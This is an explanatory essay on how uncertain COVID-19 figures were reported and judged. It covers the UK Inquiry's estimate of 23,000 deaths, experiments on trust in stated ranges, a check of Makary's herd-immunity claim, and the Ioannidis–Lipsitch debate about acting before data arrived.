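Some people think hesitation was the greater fault in early 2020. When Ioannidis called for better data in March, the Yale epidemiologist Gregg Gonsalves replied that everyone already knew the information was incomplete, and asked, "Do you sit and wait for it in a pandemic?" Marc Lipsitch of Harvard thought dwelling on gaps in the data missed the point while bodies were piling up in Italian churches. Within five weeks, critics had faulted Ioannidis for demanding too much evidence and then for claiming too much from too little. Both criticisms can be fair, because they concern different claims.

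The experiments on confidence support part of this view. In the weight-guessing study without feedback, advisers who expressed low confidence had less influence even when they were always right. An institution that uses vague language when it has good reason to be confident can therefore lose its audience to someone who knows less. WHO gave no official estimate of the IFR until August 2020, although other experts had put it at about 1% in March. Until then, people looking for a WHO figure were likely to find only the crude fatality rate. A wide range with a clear explanation would probably have served them better than no estimate.

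Cautious phrases can also mislead when listeners hear more in them than the speaker meant. "There is no evidence of many hidden infections" could mean that researchers looked carefully and found none, or that nobody had looked. The difference can be large. Suppose an official thinks hidden infections are equally likely to be common or rare, and a search never finds many when they are rare. If the search would detect them 90% of the time when they are common, finding nothing lowers the probability that they are common from 50% to 9%. If it would detect them only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 47%.

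Bruce Aylward said early on that he saw no evidence of many hidden infections in China, with a caveat about antibody tests. Tests for the virus itself could not find people who had already recovered, so anyone who missed the caveat could have misread his remark to mean that the hidden infections did not exist.

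## How to report an uncertain figure, and what it does to trust

Aylward spoke early in a new epidemic, with little data and little time. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the official investigation into how the country handled the pandemic, had years of evidence and still overstated one of its main figures. In November 2025 it published an 800-page report on the decisions of the UK's four governments. The executive summary said modelling had "established" that if a mandatory lockdown had begun on or just after 16 March 2020, a week before the real one, deaths in England up to 1 July would have been 48% lower, a difference of about 23,000.

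Other accounts worded the same estimate differently. The table compares the executive summary and the main report with a statement by the Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, in *Module 2 Report*; the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*; and the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

| Text | Wording of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Main report | it is "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect |
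| Hallett's statement | "the evidence suggests" that deaths "would have been reduced" |
| In Brief summary | "Modelling shows" that there "would have been" fewer deaths |
| Executive summary | modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced" |
| BBC | the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths" |

Neither Hallett's statement nor the In Brief summary gave a range, and the BBC's sentence did not mention a model.

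### Where the 23,000 came from

The estimate comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), which modelled each of England's seven health service regions separately. In the model, people become infected and then recover or die, with separate paths through hospitals and care homes. The researchers fitted the model to 2020 data on deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, test results and antibody surveys. They let the trend in transmission change only on the dates of key policy changes. Then they reran the model with the first lockdown a week earlier.

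The model gave 48,600 deaths by 1 July 2020 with the real dates and 25,600 with the earlier lockdown (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). The Inquiry subtracted the second figure from the first to get 23,000. Subtracting the two ends of the interval from 48,600 gives 32,700 and 10,200, so the benefit could have been less than half the published figure or about 40% larger. Knock and colleagues wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths by this much, and warned that it might also have led to a larger second wave.

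A large benefit is plausible because the epidemic was growing so fast. If infections double every T days and every measure starts a week earlier, then

infections remaining = 2^(−7/T)

In a 2023 witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, a co-author of the study, put the doubling time in mid-March at around four days. At that rate, acting a week earlier would have left 30% of the infections, so deaths would have fallen by about 70% if the infection fatality rate (IFR) stayed the same. In June 2020, Ferguson had told a parliamentary committee that acting a week earlier might have halved deaths, an estimate he later called "deliberately conservative".

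The model's reduction was well below 70%. In his witness statement, Ferguson puts it at 48% by the end of November 2020 and explains that the autumn wave would have grown slightly faster after a smaller spring one. But the autumn wave can't explain why Knock and colleagues' totals for 1 July also imply a reduction of only 47%. The Inquiry gave the 48% as the figure for 1 July instead of the end of November, though this hardly changes the number.

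### An estimate that nobody can check

The 23,000 figure is a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy. Unlike a forecast, it can't be checked against a later count.

Researchers can check whether a model reproduces what happened, but this is a weak test of its claims about what would have happened under a different policy. Suppose two models match every recorded death in England. In one, people cut their contacts because of the legal order on 23 March. In the other, most had already done so in the previous week, after government advice and alarming news from Italy. Moving the legal order a week earlier prevents many deaths in the first model and far fewer in the second, and researchers cannot tell from the death records which model is right.

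Comparing countries helps, because governments introduced different measures at different times. But the comparison assumes that people in different countries respond in similar ways and the policies are comparable. Ferguson points out that Denmark's lockdown banned public gatherings of more than ten people, while the first UK lockdown banned gatherings of more than two.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used another model to examine what would have happened in England if both voluntary distancing and the mandatory lockdown had started a week earlier. It reports 74% fewer confirmed cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June 2020. The reduction in deaths is above the range implied by Knock and colleagues' interval, even though it covers one month less. An interval from one model usually doesn't account for the possibility that the model itself is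 wrong.

### The regulator's objections

Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, wrote to the Inquiry on 19 February 2026. The Inquiry is outside the regulator's legal remit, so he offered advice based on the UK's Standards for the Public Use of Statistics, Data and Wider Analysis (Humpherson, 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). According to the Inquiry, the regulator's position is that public bodies must use figures transparently and with integrity, clarity and accuracy. Humpherson did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about when lockdown should have begun.

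He objected to the words "established" and "would have been reduced", which he thought overstated confidence in the 48% and could mislead the public. He noted that some of a model's uncertainty can be expressed as an interval, but some comes from assumptions the modellers cannot avoid.

He also objected that the Inquiry had described the wrong scenario. On 16 March 2020 the government had advised people to keep their distance and to isolate if they or someone in their household had symptoms. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved this advice a week earlier, to 9 March, as well as the lockdown, to 16 March, but the executive summary had attributed the whole effect to an earlier lockdown.

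This difference could be large. Suppose infections doubled every four days before the advice and every eight days after it, and deaths were proportional to the number of people infected when lockdown began. Moving both steps a week earlier would cut deaths by 70%. Keeping the early part of March as it was and imposing a lockdown on 16 March, instead of the advice, would cut them by 45%. These growth rates are invented, but the second scenario is the one the Inquiry described, and the study it relied on did not model that scenario.

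The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026), a reply sent the same day, accepted that "established" was "too definitive". The Inquiry attributed the wording to condensing 800 pages. It promised to strengthen checks on the statistics in its summaries and to publish the reply beside the report. It stood by its finding that locking down a week earlier would have saved many thousands of lives, which it said was based on all the evidence rather than one model.

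The Inquiry replied that Knock and colleagues had not made clear that their scenario moved the advice as well as the lockdown, and that Ferguson's confirmation did "not change the position". The first point is fair. Humpherson also acknowledged that the paper did not spell this out, and Ferguson's own witness statement described the scenario only as moving the lockdown from 23 to 16 March. This explains the Inquiry's mistake, but 23,000 is still not the right estimate for a lockdown on 16 March with no earlier advice.

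### Critics who were just as certain

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They and the regulator largely agreed about the wording. Other critics countered the Inquiry's overconfident claim with overconfident claims of their own.

Writing for UnHerd (2025), the economist David Paton called the idea that one more week of lockdown would have almost halved deaths "simply not credible". He cited a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. He also wrote that peer-reviewed evidence showed the UK's lockdowns had increased excess mortality. These are counterfactual estimates too, and each depends on an assumption about how people would have behaved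 without a lockdown. Paton gave no range for either.

The 3% and the 48% also measure different things. If most people would have stayed at home anyway, a legal order might reduce deaths by only a further 3%, while moving the whole change in behaviour a week earlier could still prevent about half of them. Suppose, in the illustration above, that the advice of 16 March had stopped infections growing. Replacing it with a lockdown on the same day would then prevent hardly any deaths, but moving both steps a week earlier would still prevent 70%. But a government could not fully achieve this, because it cannot bring forward the news and the rising death toll that also made people stay at home.

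Paton calls it "now-well-established" that transmission was not growing exponentially just before lockdown. He relies on Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, who found that infections in England were falling before all three national lockdowns. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) also argue that UK presentations of risk tended to overplay the danger of the virus and underplay the dangers of the response. But Knock and colleagues found that only national lockdowns consistently reduced transmission enough for infections to fall.

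Hospital data limit how early infections could have first peaked. Ferguson reports 2,836 newly diagnosed patients in English hospitals from 16 to 22 March and 9,117 in the following week. Patients were admitted nine days after infection on average, so about three times as many people were infected around 14 to 20 March as in the week before. That fits a peak a few days before 23 March but is hard to reconcile with one much earlier, and neither side had good reason to call the question settled.

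Sweden is weaker evidence than Paton suggests. He writes that the Imperial modellers had predicted an unprecedented loss of life there without a lockdown, yet Sweden had one of the lowest excess death rates in western Europe. Ferguson replies that the Imperial report modelled reductions in contact and never used the word "lockdown". Swedes reduced their contacts almost as much as people in neighbouring Denmark, mostly by following recommendations, though infections took longer to start falling. Sweden therefore shows that a largely voluntary approach can work in one country, but it does not show that early action makes no difference.

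Hallett's statement that lockdowns "undoubtedly saved lives" fails the same test as Paton's claims. It is easy to defend if the alternative is that nobody changed their behaviour, but it needs an estimate and a range if the alternative is continued advice without a legal order. Ferguson wrote that "we will never know" whether a more voluntary approach would have worked in the UK.

### What a range does to trust

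Officials and scientists often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce the public's trust in them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with a total of 4,249 participants, and in a fifth experiment on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a vague statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust in the number and in the people who wrote the text.

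*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others also saw a vague statement like the one in the earlier experiment. The table shows how these two groups' ratings on seven-point scales differed from those of people who saw only the number.

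| | van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number, with a range | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Trust in the number, with a vague statement | −1.01 | −0.26 |
| Trust in the source, with a range | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Trust in the source, with a vague statement | −0.36 | −0.12 |

The range had at most a small effect on trust in the number, and neither study found a clear effect on trust in the source. Vague statements lowered both kinds of trust more. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. A range lowered trust in the source by 0.03, which could easily be chance, and a vague statement lowered it by 0.21.

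The BBC experiment used a real news story from October 2019. Different readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those who saw the range rated the figure 0.25 points more uncertain than those who saw the figure alone, a slight difference. The researchers found no significant difference in trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. This test is more realistic, but unemployment is a familiar statistic with a narrow range, and these readers already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7.

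The results were similar for politically disputed figures. In the fourth online experiment, which used UK migration statistics, opponents of immigration trusted the figure less than supporters did, but both groups reacted to stated uncertainty in much the same way.

#### Do readers take in the range?

Ranges may do little harm partly because readers take little notice of them. In a second study, Kerr and colleagues showed 2,309 people in the UK either the average number of daily COVID-19 deaths for the past week (555) or a forecast for the next week (591). Adding a range did not make either figure seem more uncertain, even though the forecast's range ran from 371 to 1,081. Van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the width of a range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was.

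Someone who learns that a figure could be almost twice as high ought to rely on it less. If trust stays the same because the reader ignored the range, the communicator has kept their credibility without informing the reader. In future experiments, researchers should therefore ask people to use the figure, for instance to decide how many hospital beds to prepare.

Single words such as "estimated" and "around" convey even less. Van der Bles and colleagues found that adding either word did not make people see a number as more uncertain. This weakens the Inquiry's defence that its main report said "estimated". "Estimated" is more accurate than "established", but many readers would probably have taken the 23,000 as fact either way.

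Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. In their own second study, which also included a forecast, they found no such effect on trust in the source. All these experiments measured immediate reactions to one message, so they did not test what happens to trust when a confident number turns out to be wrong, which is when a range might help most.

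### What to publish with an uncertain figure

Manski argues that researchers and officials acknowledged the uncertainties about COVID-19 but seldom measured them. They knew that gaps in the data obscured the course of the pandemic, and that the available data and models limited how well anyone could predict a policy's effects. But a minister choosing between policies needs to know how large those uncertainties are. When they aren't measured, two analysts can make different strong assumptions, reach opposite conclusions from the same data and sound equally sure, much as the Inquiry and Paton did.

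Zelner and colleagues separate three sources of uncertainty in a model. The first is chance, which affects who infects whom and which infections get recorded. The second is that modellers do not know the exact value of inputs such as the incubation period, and the third is that the structure of the model may be wrong. Zelner and colleagues advise modellers to include as much of this uncertainty as possible in the main result, instead of leaving it to a separate sensitivity analysis. Because a team cannot fully test its own model, they also recommend publishing the code and data so that others can look for faults.

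Their advice and the dispute over the 23,000 deaths suggest some rules for anyone who publishes such a figure.

A reader needs to know what the figure measures, for which population and over what dates. If it is a counterfactual estimate, the reader also needs to know every event that the modellers changed. The Inquiry named England and gave an end date, but it incorrectly described what the modellers had changed.

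The figure also needs a range and the probability that the true value lies within it. Without the probability, readers can't tell whether the range covers every possible value or only the middle half of the likely ones. It is best to include a central estimate as well. In the third online experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, a range on its own and a number followed by "±99,000" each reduced trust in the number by about half a point, but a central estimate followed by a range did not clearly reduce it.

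Writers should list the main assumptions and show how much each one changes the estimate. The minutes of SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, for 10 March 2020 say that the country had as many as 5,000 to 10,000 cases. Ferguson explains that he and John Edmunds had assumed an infection fatality rate (IFR) of 1%, so that each death implied 100 infections about two weeks earlier. They also assumed that the epidemic had grown tenfold since then, so each recorded death implied about 1,000 current infections. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

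| Change to the assumptions | Estimated infections |
|---|---|
| None | 5,000–10,000 |
| Half of the deaths had gone unrecorded | 10,000–20,000 |
| The IFR was 0.5% | 10,000–20,000 |
| Infections doubled every three days, not about every four | 13,000–25,000 |

A table like this would have shown ministers that the true number could easily be more than twice the estimate. Ferguson now thinks the range was almost certainly much too low, because health workers had probably missed many of the early deaths.

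A report should state any important gap in the data beside the figure. In February 2020 SAGE's minutes recorded that the UK had eight confirmed cases, all infected abroad. This was true, but only people who had travelled from a high-risk area could get a test, so the figure could not show whether the virus was spreading within the UK. Adding "we have not tested people who did not travel" would have prevented readers from misunderstanding the figure.

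A report should state its estimate separately from its recommendation. The In Brief summary moves directly from the judgement that lockdown should have started a week earlier to the 23,000 deaths, as though the number were enough to justify the judgement. A recommendation also depends on the harm that lockdowns do and on how people weigh that harm against the lives saved. Paton was right to ask for that comparison, although Hallett did list many of the harms and left the details to later reports. If the Inquiry's finding rests on all the evidence, as it told the regulator, separating the estimate from the recommendation would also have protected the finding from an error in one estimate.

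Publishers should correct a figure wherever it first appeared, and explain whether the data, the model or the policy changed. Zelner and colleagues criticise the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a US research centre whose forecasts of COVID-19 deaths changed repeatedly in spring 2020. Its model wrongly assumed that deaths would fall as quickly as they had risen, and the institute eventually replaced it. But it attributed the higher forecasts to states relaxing their social distancing rules. This implied that each forecast had been right for its circumstances, when the revisions were evidence that the model was unreliable.

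#### The Inquiry's sentence rewritten

The sentence in the executive summary could have read:

> One model estimates that if the advice of 16 March 2020 and the lockdown of 23 March had each come a week earlier, England would have had about 23,000 fewer COVID-19 deaths by 1 July (95% interval 10,000 to 33,000).

This has 40 words, four fewer than the original, so the need for a short summary was not a good reason to leave out the range. The interval comes from the subtraction described above and treats the 48,600 deaths under the real dates as known, so the modellers should calculate it properly before anyone publishes it. Two more sentences would cover the main assumptions and gaps:

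> The interval assumes that the model is right about why infections fell. Another model gives 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. Neither figure shows what the lockdown would have achieved without the earlier advice, or includes deaths in later waves.

A newspaper short of space could write that acting a week earlier "might have prevented 10,000 to 33,000 deaths, one model suggests". Critics could still dispute the model, but they could no longer fairly accuse the Inquiry of presenting its estimate as fact.

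### Would stated doubt lead to inaction or help opponents?

Some officials worry that people will ignore advice if experts admit uncertainty. Wegwarth, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications*, showed 2,011 German residents four messages about COVID-19. The largest share, 32%, preferred the message that expressed the most uncertainty, in both words and numbers. Another 25% preferred one that explicitly denied any uncertainty, 22% one that expressed uncertainty only in words, and 21% one that did not mention uncertainty. People also most often ranked the most uncertain message first for how likely it was to make them follow the rules. It did especially well among people who thought the government's measures were exaggerated.

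This is encouraging, but people are often wrong about what would change their behaviour, and nearly half preferred a message without uncertainty. The survey shows that admitting doubt need not put most people off, but it doesn't show that doing so makes them comply.

Leaving out uncertainty can also encourage inaction. Ferguson thought the February statement about eight imported cases "risked complacency". In an email of 21 February 2020 to Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, he called the epidemiological data "patchy" but still urged the government to assume the virus was already spreading in the UK. He warned against treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence". An adviser can say the data are poor and recommend immediate action in the same message. Whether that action is wise depends on how much harm a delay could do as well as on the estimate.

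The worry that opponents will exploit uncertainty is stronger. A campaigner against lockdowns could quote only the 10,000 from the rewritten sentence, and one in favour could quote only the 33,000. We can learn little about this from the experiments by van der Bles and Kerr, because participants saw no opponent trying to exploit the uncertainty. But a numerical range at least limits what an honest opponent can claim, whereas a vague statement that the figure "could be higher or lower" lets each side imagine any number it likes. False certainty also gives opponents something to exploit, as the Inquiry found when the regulator publicly rebuked it over one word in a summary.

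*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, describes a useful way to give decision-makers a plain "safe" or "not safe" when they want one. If decision-makers define in advance how certain they need to be, scientists can give an unqualified answer whenever the evidence meets that standard. The same method would work for epidemic figures. For example, an official who accepted Stoye's assumptions about Italy could have rejected the flu comparison without hedging.

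The EFSA article also describes the evidence on public confidence as mixed, with some studies finding that stated uncertainty lowers it and others that it raises it. Kerr and colleagues never found an increase in trust. Publishing ranges may therefore not make an organisation seem more trustworthy. The better reason to publish them is that people making decisions need to know how wrong the figure could be.

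## Weighing a confident claim and acting before the figure is known

On 18 February 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published *We'll Have Herd Immunity by April*, an opinion piece by Marty Makary, a professor of surgery at Johns Hopkins. Makary estimated that about 55% of Americans already had immunity to COVID-19 from an earlier infection. The article drew more than 220,000 interactions on Facebook, according to *Misleading Wall Street Journal opinion piece makes the unsubstantiated claim*, a Health Feedback fact-check for which several scientists reviewed the piece.

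A reader can check a claim like this in five steps:

1. Write the claim as a calculation and list its inputs.
2. Replace each input with other credible values and see how far the answer moves.
3. Work out what value each input needs for the claim to hold.
4. Compare the answer with data that do not depend on the same inputs.
5. Check the step from the figure to the conclusion.

### Had most Americans already caught the virus?

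Makary estimated the number of infections in two ways, one of which used confirmed cases. He wrote that testing had found between 10% and 25% of infections, depending on the date, and took an average of one in 6.5. With 28 million confirmed cases, that gives 182 million infections, or 55% of about 330 million Americans.

The other used deaths. COVID-19 had killed about 0.15% of the population, and Makary assumed an infection fatality rate (IFR) of 0.23%, the same as the corrected median in Ioannidis's worldwide review. The calculation is

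share infected = deaths per head ÷ IFR = 0.15% ÷ 0.23% = 65%

Marm Kilpatrick, a disease ecologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told Health Feedback that the best estimate of the US infection fatality rate (IFR) was 0.6%, with an interval of 0.51% to 0.7%. With the same number of deaths, an IFR of 0.6% would mean that 25% of the US population had been infected.

| Starting point | Assumption | Share of Americans infected |
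|---|---|---|
| Deaths | IFR of 0.23% | 65% |
| Deaths | IFR of 0.6% | 25% |
| Cases | tests found 1 infection in 6.5 | 55% |
| Cases | tests found 1 infection in 4 | 34% |

The counts of deaths and cases are the same throughout, so the conclusion depends on the IFR and the detection rate. For most Americans to have caught the virus, the IFR had to be below 0.30%, or tests had to have found fewer than one infection in 5.9. An IFR below 0.30% was unlikely in a country with as many old people as the United States. The two calculations seem to support each other only because both use inputs that produce a high number of infections.

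Makary's detection rate was easier to defend. CDC had estimated that one in 7.2 infections was reported up to September 2020. Its *Estimated Disease Burden of COVID-19* (2021), in a revision dated 15 January 2021, changed this to one in 4.6 up to December, with an interval of 4.0 to 5.4. New data had shown that people with symptoms were more likely to seek care or a test than the agency had assumed. At one in 4.6, Makary's 28 million cases imply that 39% of Americans had been infected.

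He also described his average as "time-weighted". If that means each month counted equally, it gives too much weight to the early months, when tests found few infections. Suppose tests found 2 million cases in an early period, when they detected 10% of infections, and 26 million in a later period, when they detected 25%. Total infections would be 20 million plus 104 million, or 38% of the population. If the two periods were equally long, the time-weighted detection rate would be 17.5%, and dividing all 28 million cases by it would give 48%.

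#### Comparing the answer with other data

CDC's model estimated 83.1 million total infections by the end of December 2020, or 25% of the population (interval 22% to 30%). This estimate does not use an IFR, but it starts from recorded cases, so it is only a partly independent check. A Columbia University model reported by Fortune (2021) estimated nearly one in three for the same period. Infections continued through the winter, and LEX 18's *CDC estimates 1 in 3 Americans have been infected with COVID-19* reports a CDC estimate of 35% for March 2021.

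Blood tests provide a check that doesn't rely on case counts or an IFR. Jones, Molina Manrique and colleagues (2023), in *Estimates of SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence and Incidence of Primary SARS-CoV-2 Infections*, tested blood donors for antibodies that infection produces but vaccination does not. They estimated that about 21% of people aged 16 and over had been infected by April–June 2021. Donors may differ from other people, and antibodies can fade, so 21% is probably too low. But for half the population to have been infected, the survey would have had to miss nearly three in five infected people.

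Kilpatrick's 25% was probably too low for mid-February as well. CDC later estimated that only about 76% of COVID-19 deaths were reported up to September 2021. If that also held in February, about 0.2% of Americans had died of COVID-19. An IFR of 0.6% would then mean that 33% had been infected, close to the agency's 35% for March, while an IFR of 0.23% would mean that 86% had been.

All these estimates for early 2021 are well below half. The claim that most Americans had been infected became true about a year later, after a large wave of the Omicron variant. A CDC antibody survey found that 58% had been infected by February 2022, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

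#### From infections to herd immunity

Even if 55% had been right, it would not have shown that the country was near herd immunity. In the simplest model, if each infected person infects R others when nobody is immune, an epidemic starts to shrink once this share of people is immune:

threshold = 1 − 1 ÷ R

The herd immunity threshold is 50% if R is 2 and 67% if R is 3. William Hanage, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Health Feedback that a variant about 50% more transmissible had arrived, which would raise R from 2 to 3.

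Makary also counted immunity from vaccination. Mediaite's *Johns Hopkins Doctor Predicts Covid ‘Will Be Mostly Gone By April’* reports that roughly 15% of the country had received a first dose. If one dose gave full protection and past infection did not affect who got vaccinated, 62% would have been immune using Makary's estimate of past infections, or 45% if only 35% had been infected. Adding the infected and vaccinated shares would count people in both groups twice.

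A national average also hides large differences between places. Hanage noted that COVID-19 had killed more than 2,500 people per million in New Jersey but about 300 per million in Hawaii. At an IFR of 0.6%, about 42% of people had been infected in New Jersey and 5% in Hawaii. Makary had cited Manaus as an example of protection through infection. But the city had a second wave worse than its first, even though researchers had estimated that 76% of residents had been infected. A new variant or fading immunity could explain this, or the 76% estimate could have been too high.

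Makary was right that cases had fallen by 77% in six weeks. Health Feedback's analysis found that the fall was real and not just due to less testing. But a fall in cases can have several causes, including changes in behaviour, so it was weak evidence for his estimate of immunity.

### The lowest possible fatality rate

New Jersey's deaths also show that 0.23% was too low for that state. If everyone in a place has caught the virus once, the IFR equals deaths divided by the whole population. If fewer people have caught it, the IFR is higher. Therefore

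IFR ≥ deaths ÷ population

In New Jersey, recorded COVID-19 deaths equalled 0.25% of the population, so an infection fatality rate of 0.23% would have required more infections than the state had residents. That rate could be correct only if at least 8% of the recorded deaths had another cause, or if many people had caught the virus twice.

The minimum is most informative in places with many deaths. Science-Based Medicine, a blog strongly critical of both Makary and Ioannidis, calculated that it was only about 0.17% for the United States as a whole in late March 2021. That rules out an IFR of 0.1%, but not 0.23%.

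Modi and colleagues estimated that excess deaths in the Italian province of Bergamo in 2020 equalled 0.57% of the population. If COVID-19 caused those deaths, the infection fatality rate (IFR) there was at least 0.57%, even if every resident caught the virus. For the IFR to have been 0.1%, more than four in five of the excess deaths must have had another cause.

Some of the excess deaths could have been patients with other illnesses whom overwhelmed hospitals failed to treat properly. Modi and colleagues argue that this was not the main reason excess deaths in Italy exceeded the official COVID-19 count. The gap was proportionally largest at the start, before hospitals filled up, and shrank as testing expanded. It was also large in regions with fewer COVID-19 deaths, where hospitals were under less pressure. This evidence is weaker for Bergamo, the worst-hit province. But if a quarter of the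 excess deaths there had other causes, the minimum would still be 0.43%.

This minimum applies only to Bergamo, since a younger population could have a lower IFR.

### How much a confident tone should count

A reader who cannot check a claim this way may have little but the speaker's confidence to go on. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence, shows how much that should count:

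odds after = odds before × (share of correct speakers who sound this sure ÷ share of mistaken speakers who sound this sure)

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being right, or odds of 30 to 70. She then hears someone state it with great confidence. If 60% of correct speakers and 40% of mistaken ones sound that confident, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, to 45 to 70, or a 39% chance.

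| Correct speakers who sound this sure | Mistaken speakers who sound this sure | Chance the claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 56% |
| 60% | 40% | 39% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 22% |

If people sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong, a reader should give their confidence no weight. This may often be true of opinion pieces. If editors prefer to publish writers who sound certain, most published pieces will sound certain, whether or not they are right.

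#### Record, bets, expertise and agreement

A speaker's record helps a reader estimate the percentages in the table. Someone whose confident claims have usually been right deserves more weight than someone who has sounded just as sure when wrong. On 9 April 2020 Ioannidis estimated that COVID-19 would kill fewer than 40,000 people in the United States "this season", and by July it had killed 132,000. He had stressed that his data were limited, so this was not an extremely confident claim, but the error was large. Gelman criticised Ioannidis for attacking other people's failed forecasts in an article without mentioning his own, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. Ioannidis acknowledged his failed forecasts in a later version of the article.

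A forecaster's track record has to reflect what they actually said. Gelman describes how the columnist John Fund accused Neil Ferguson of a string of bad forecasts by treating the upper ends of Ferguson's ranges as predictions. A sound warning can also look wrong afterwards because people acted on it and stayed at home.

Willingness to bet shows whether a speaker believes the claim. Someone who is 90% sure should be willing to risk up to $9 to win $1. A refusal is weak evidence of doubt, because many people dislike gambling. A willing bettor may still be wrong. Small bets are also weak evidence of belief when a commentator gains much more from the publicity. A long record of bets is more useful, because it also shows how often the speaker was right.

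Readers should consider a speaker's relevant expertise before their tone when judging how likely a claim is to be true. Tara Smith, an epidemiologist at Kent State University, thought the errors in Makary's article were probably due to his lack of training in infectious disease. That lack of training is a reason to check his inputs, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. Ioannidis is a professor of epidemiology, and his forecast still missed by a wide margin.

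Agreement between experts can count for much more than one expert's opinion if they reached their views separately. 13News Now asked four specialists at different institutions about Makary's prediction, and none agreed with it. Suppose each would reject a false claim 80% of the time and a true one 20% of the time. If the claim initially had a 30% chance of being right, one rejection would lower that to about 10%, and four independent rejections would lower it to about 0.2%. But if all four relied on the same CDC estimate, their agreement might count for little more than one opinion.

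Once a reader has checked the calculation, the speaker's tone adds very little evidence. Makary's confidence, for example, did not make 0.23% a better estimate of the US fatality rate.

### Ioannidis and Lipsitch on acting without data

A government may have to act while the figure it needs is still very uncertain. In March 2020 Ioannidis and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, agreed that the data on COVID-19 were poor but drew different conclusions about what to do. Ioannidis (2020), in *A fiasco in the making*, the STAT essay of 17 March, argued roughly as follows:

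1. Nobody knew how many people had caught the virus. Testing might be missing infections by a factor of three or 300.
2. Fatality rates calculated from recorded cases, such as WHO's 3.4%, were therefore meaningless.
3. The best evidence came from the *Diamond Princess*, a quarantined cruise ship where seven of about 700 infected people had died. Adjusted to the ages of the US population, that gave an IFR of 0.125%, with a plausible range of 0.05% to 1%.
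4. At 0.05%, COVID-19 would be less deadly than seasonal flu, and locking down the world might be "totally irrational".
5. Nobody knew whether the measures worked, and some might backfire. Children kept out of school could spend more time with elderly relatives, for example.
6. Lockdowns lasting months could do enormous harm, including financial crisis and civil unrest.
7. Governments therefore needed to test random samples of people repeatedly to guide their decisions.

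The range in the third step was reasonable. With seven deaths, chance variation alone would give a range of about 0.05% to 0.26%. Ioannidis widened this because some patients might still die and because tourists might be healthier or sicker than other people. Most later estimates for the United States were between 0.4% and 1%, within his range but nearer the top.

His illustration of 10,000 US deaths was much weaker. It combined an IFR of 0.3% with the assumption that only 1% of Americans would be infected, and he gave no reason for the 1%. With the same IFR and half the population infected, there would be about 495,000 deaths.

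Lipsitch (2020) replied the next day in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*. He agreed that the number of infections and the risk from each were unknown. But the number of severe cases is the product of the two, and doctors could already see that it was "fearsome" wherever the virus spread freely. If ten times as many people had been infected as officials thought, each infection was a tenth as dangerous, but the same number of patients still needed intensive care.

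Lipsitch then argued against waiting. Demand for intensive care lags infections by about three weeks, so a government that waits for hospitals to fill allows three more weeks of spread. If infections double every four days, they increase about 38-fold in that time. Lipsitch told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that the United States had about 2.8 intensive-care beds per 10,000 adults, the same as the rate of critical cases in Wuhan on its worst day. Guangzhou, which acted early, needed a hundredth as many beds as Wuhan at its peak.

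The number of severe cases so far does not show how many are still to come. If there were 300 times as many infections as recorded cases, many people in the worst-hit places might already be immune, and the epidemic there could soon peak without further measures. Lipsitch answered that well-tested countries had perhaps twice as many infections as recorded cases, and that nowhere near half of any population had been infected. Testing missed far more infections than that in many places, but he was right that most populations were nowhere near immunity.

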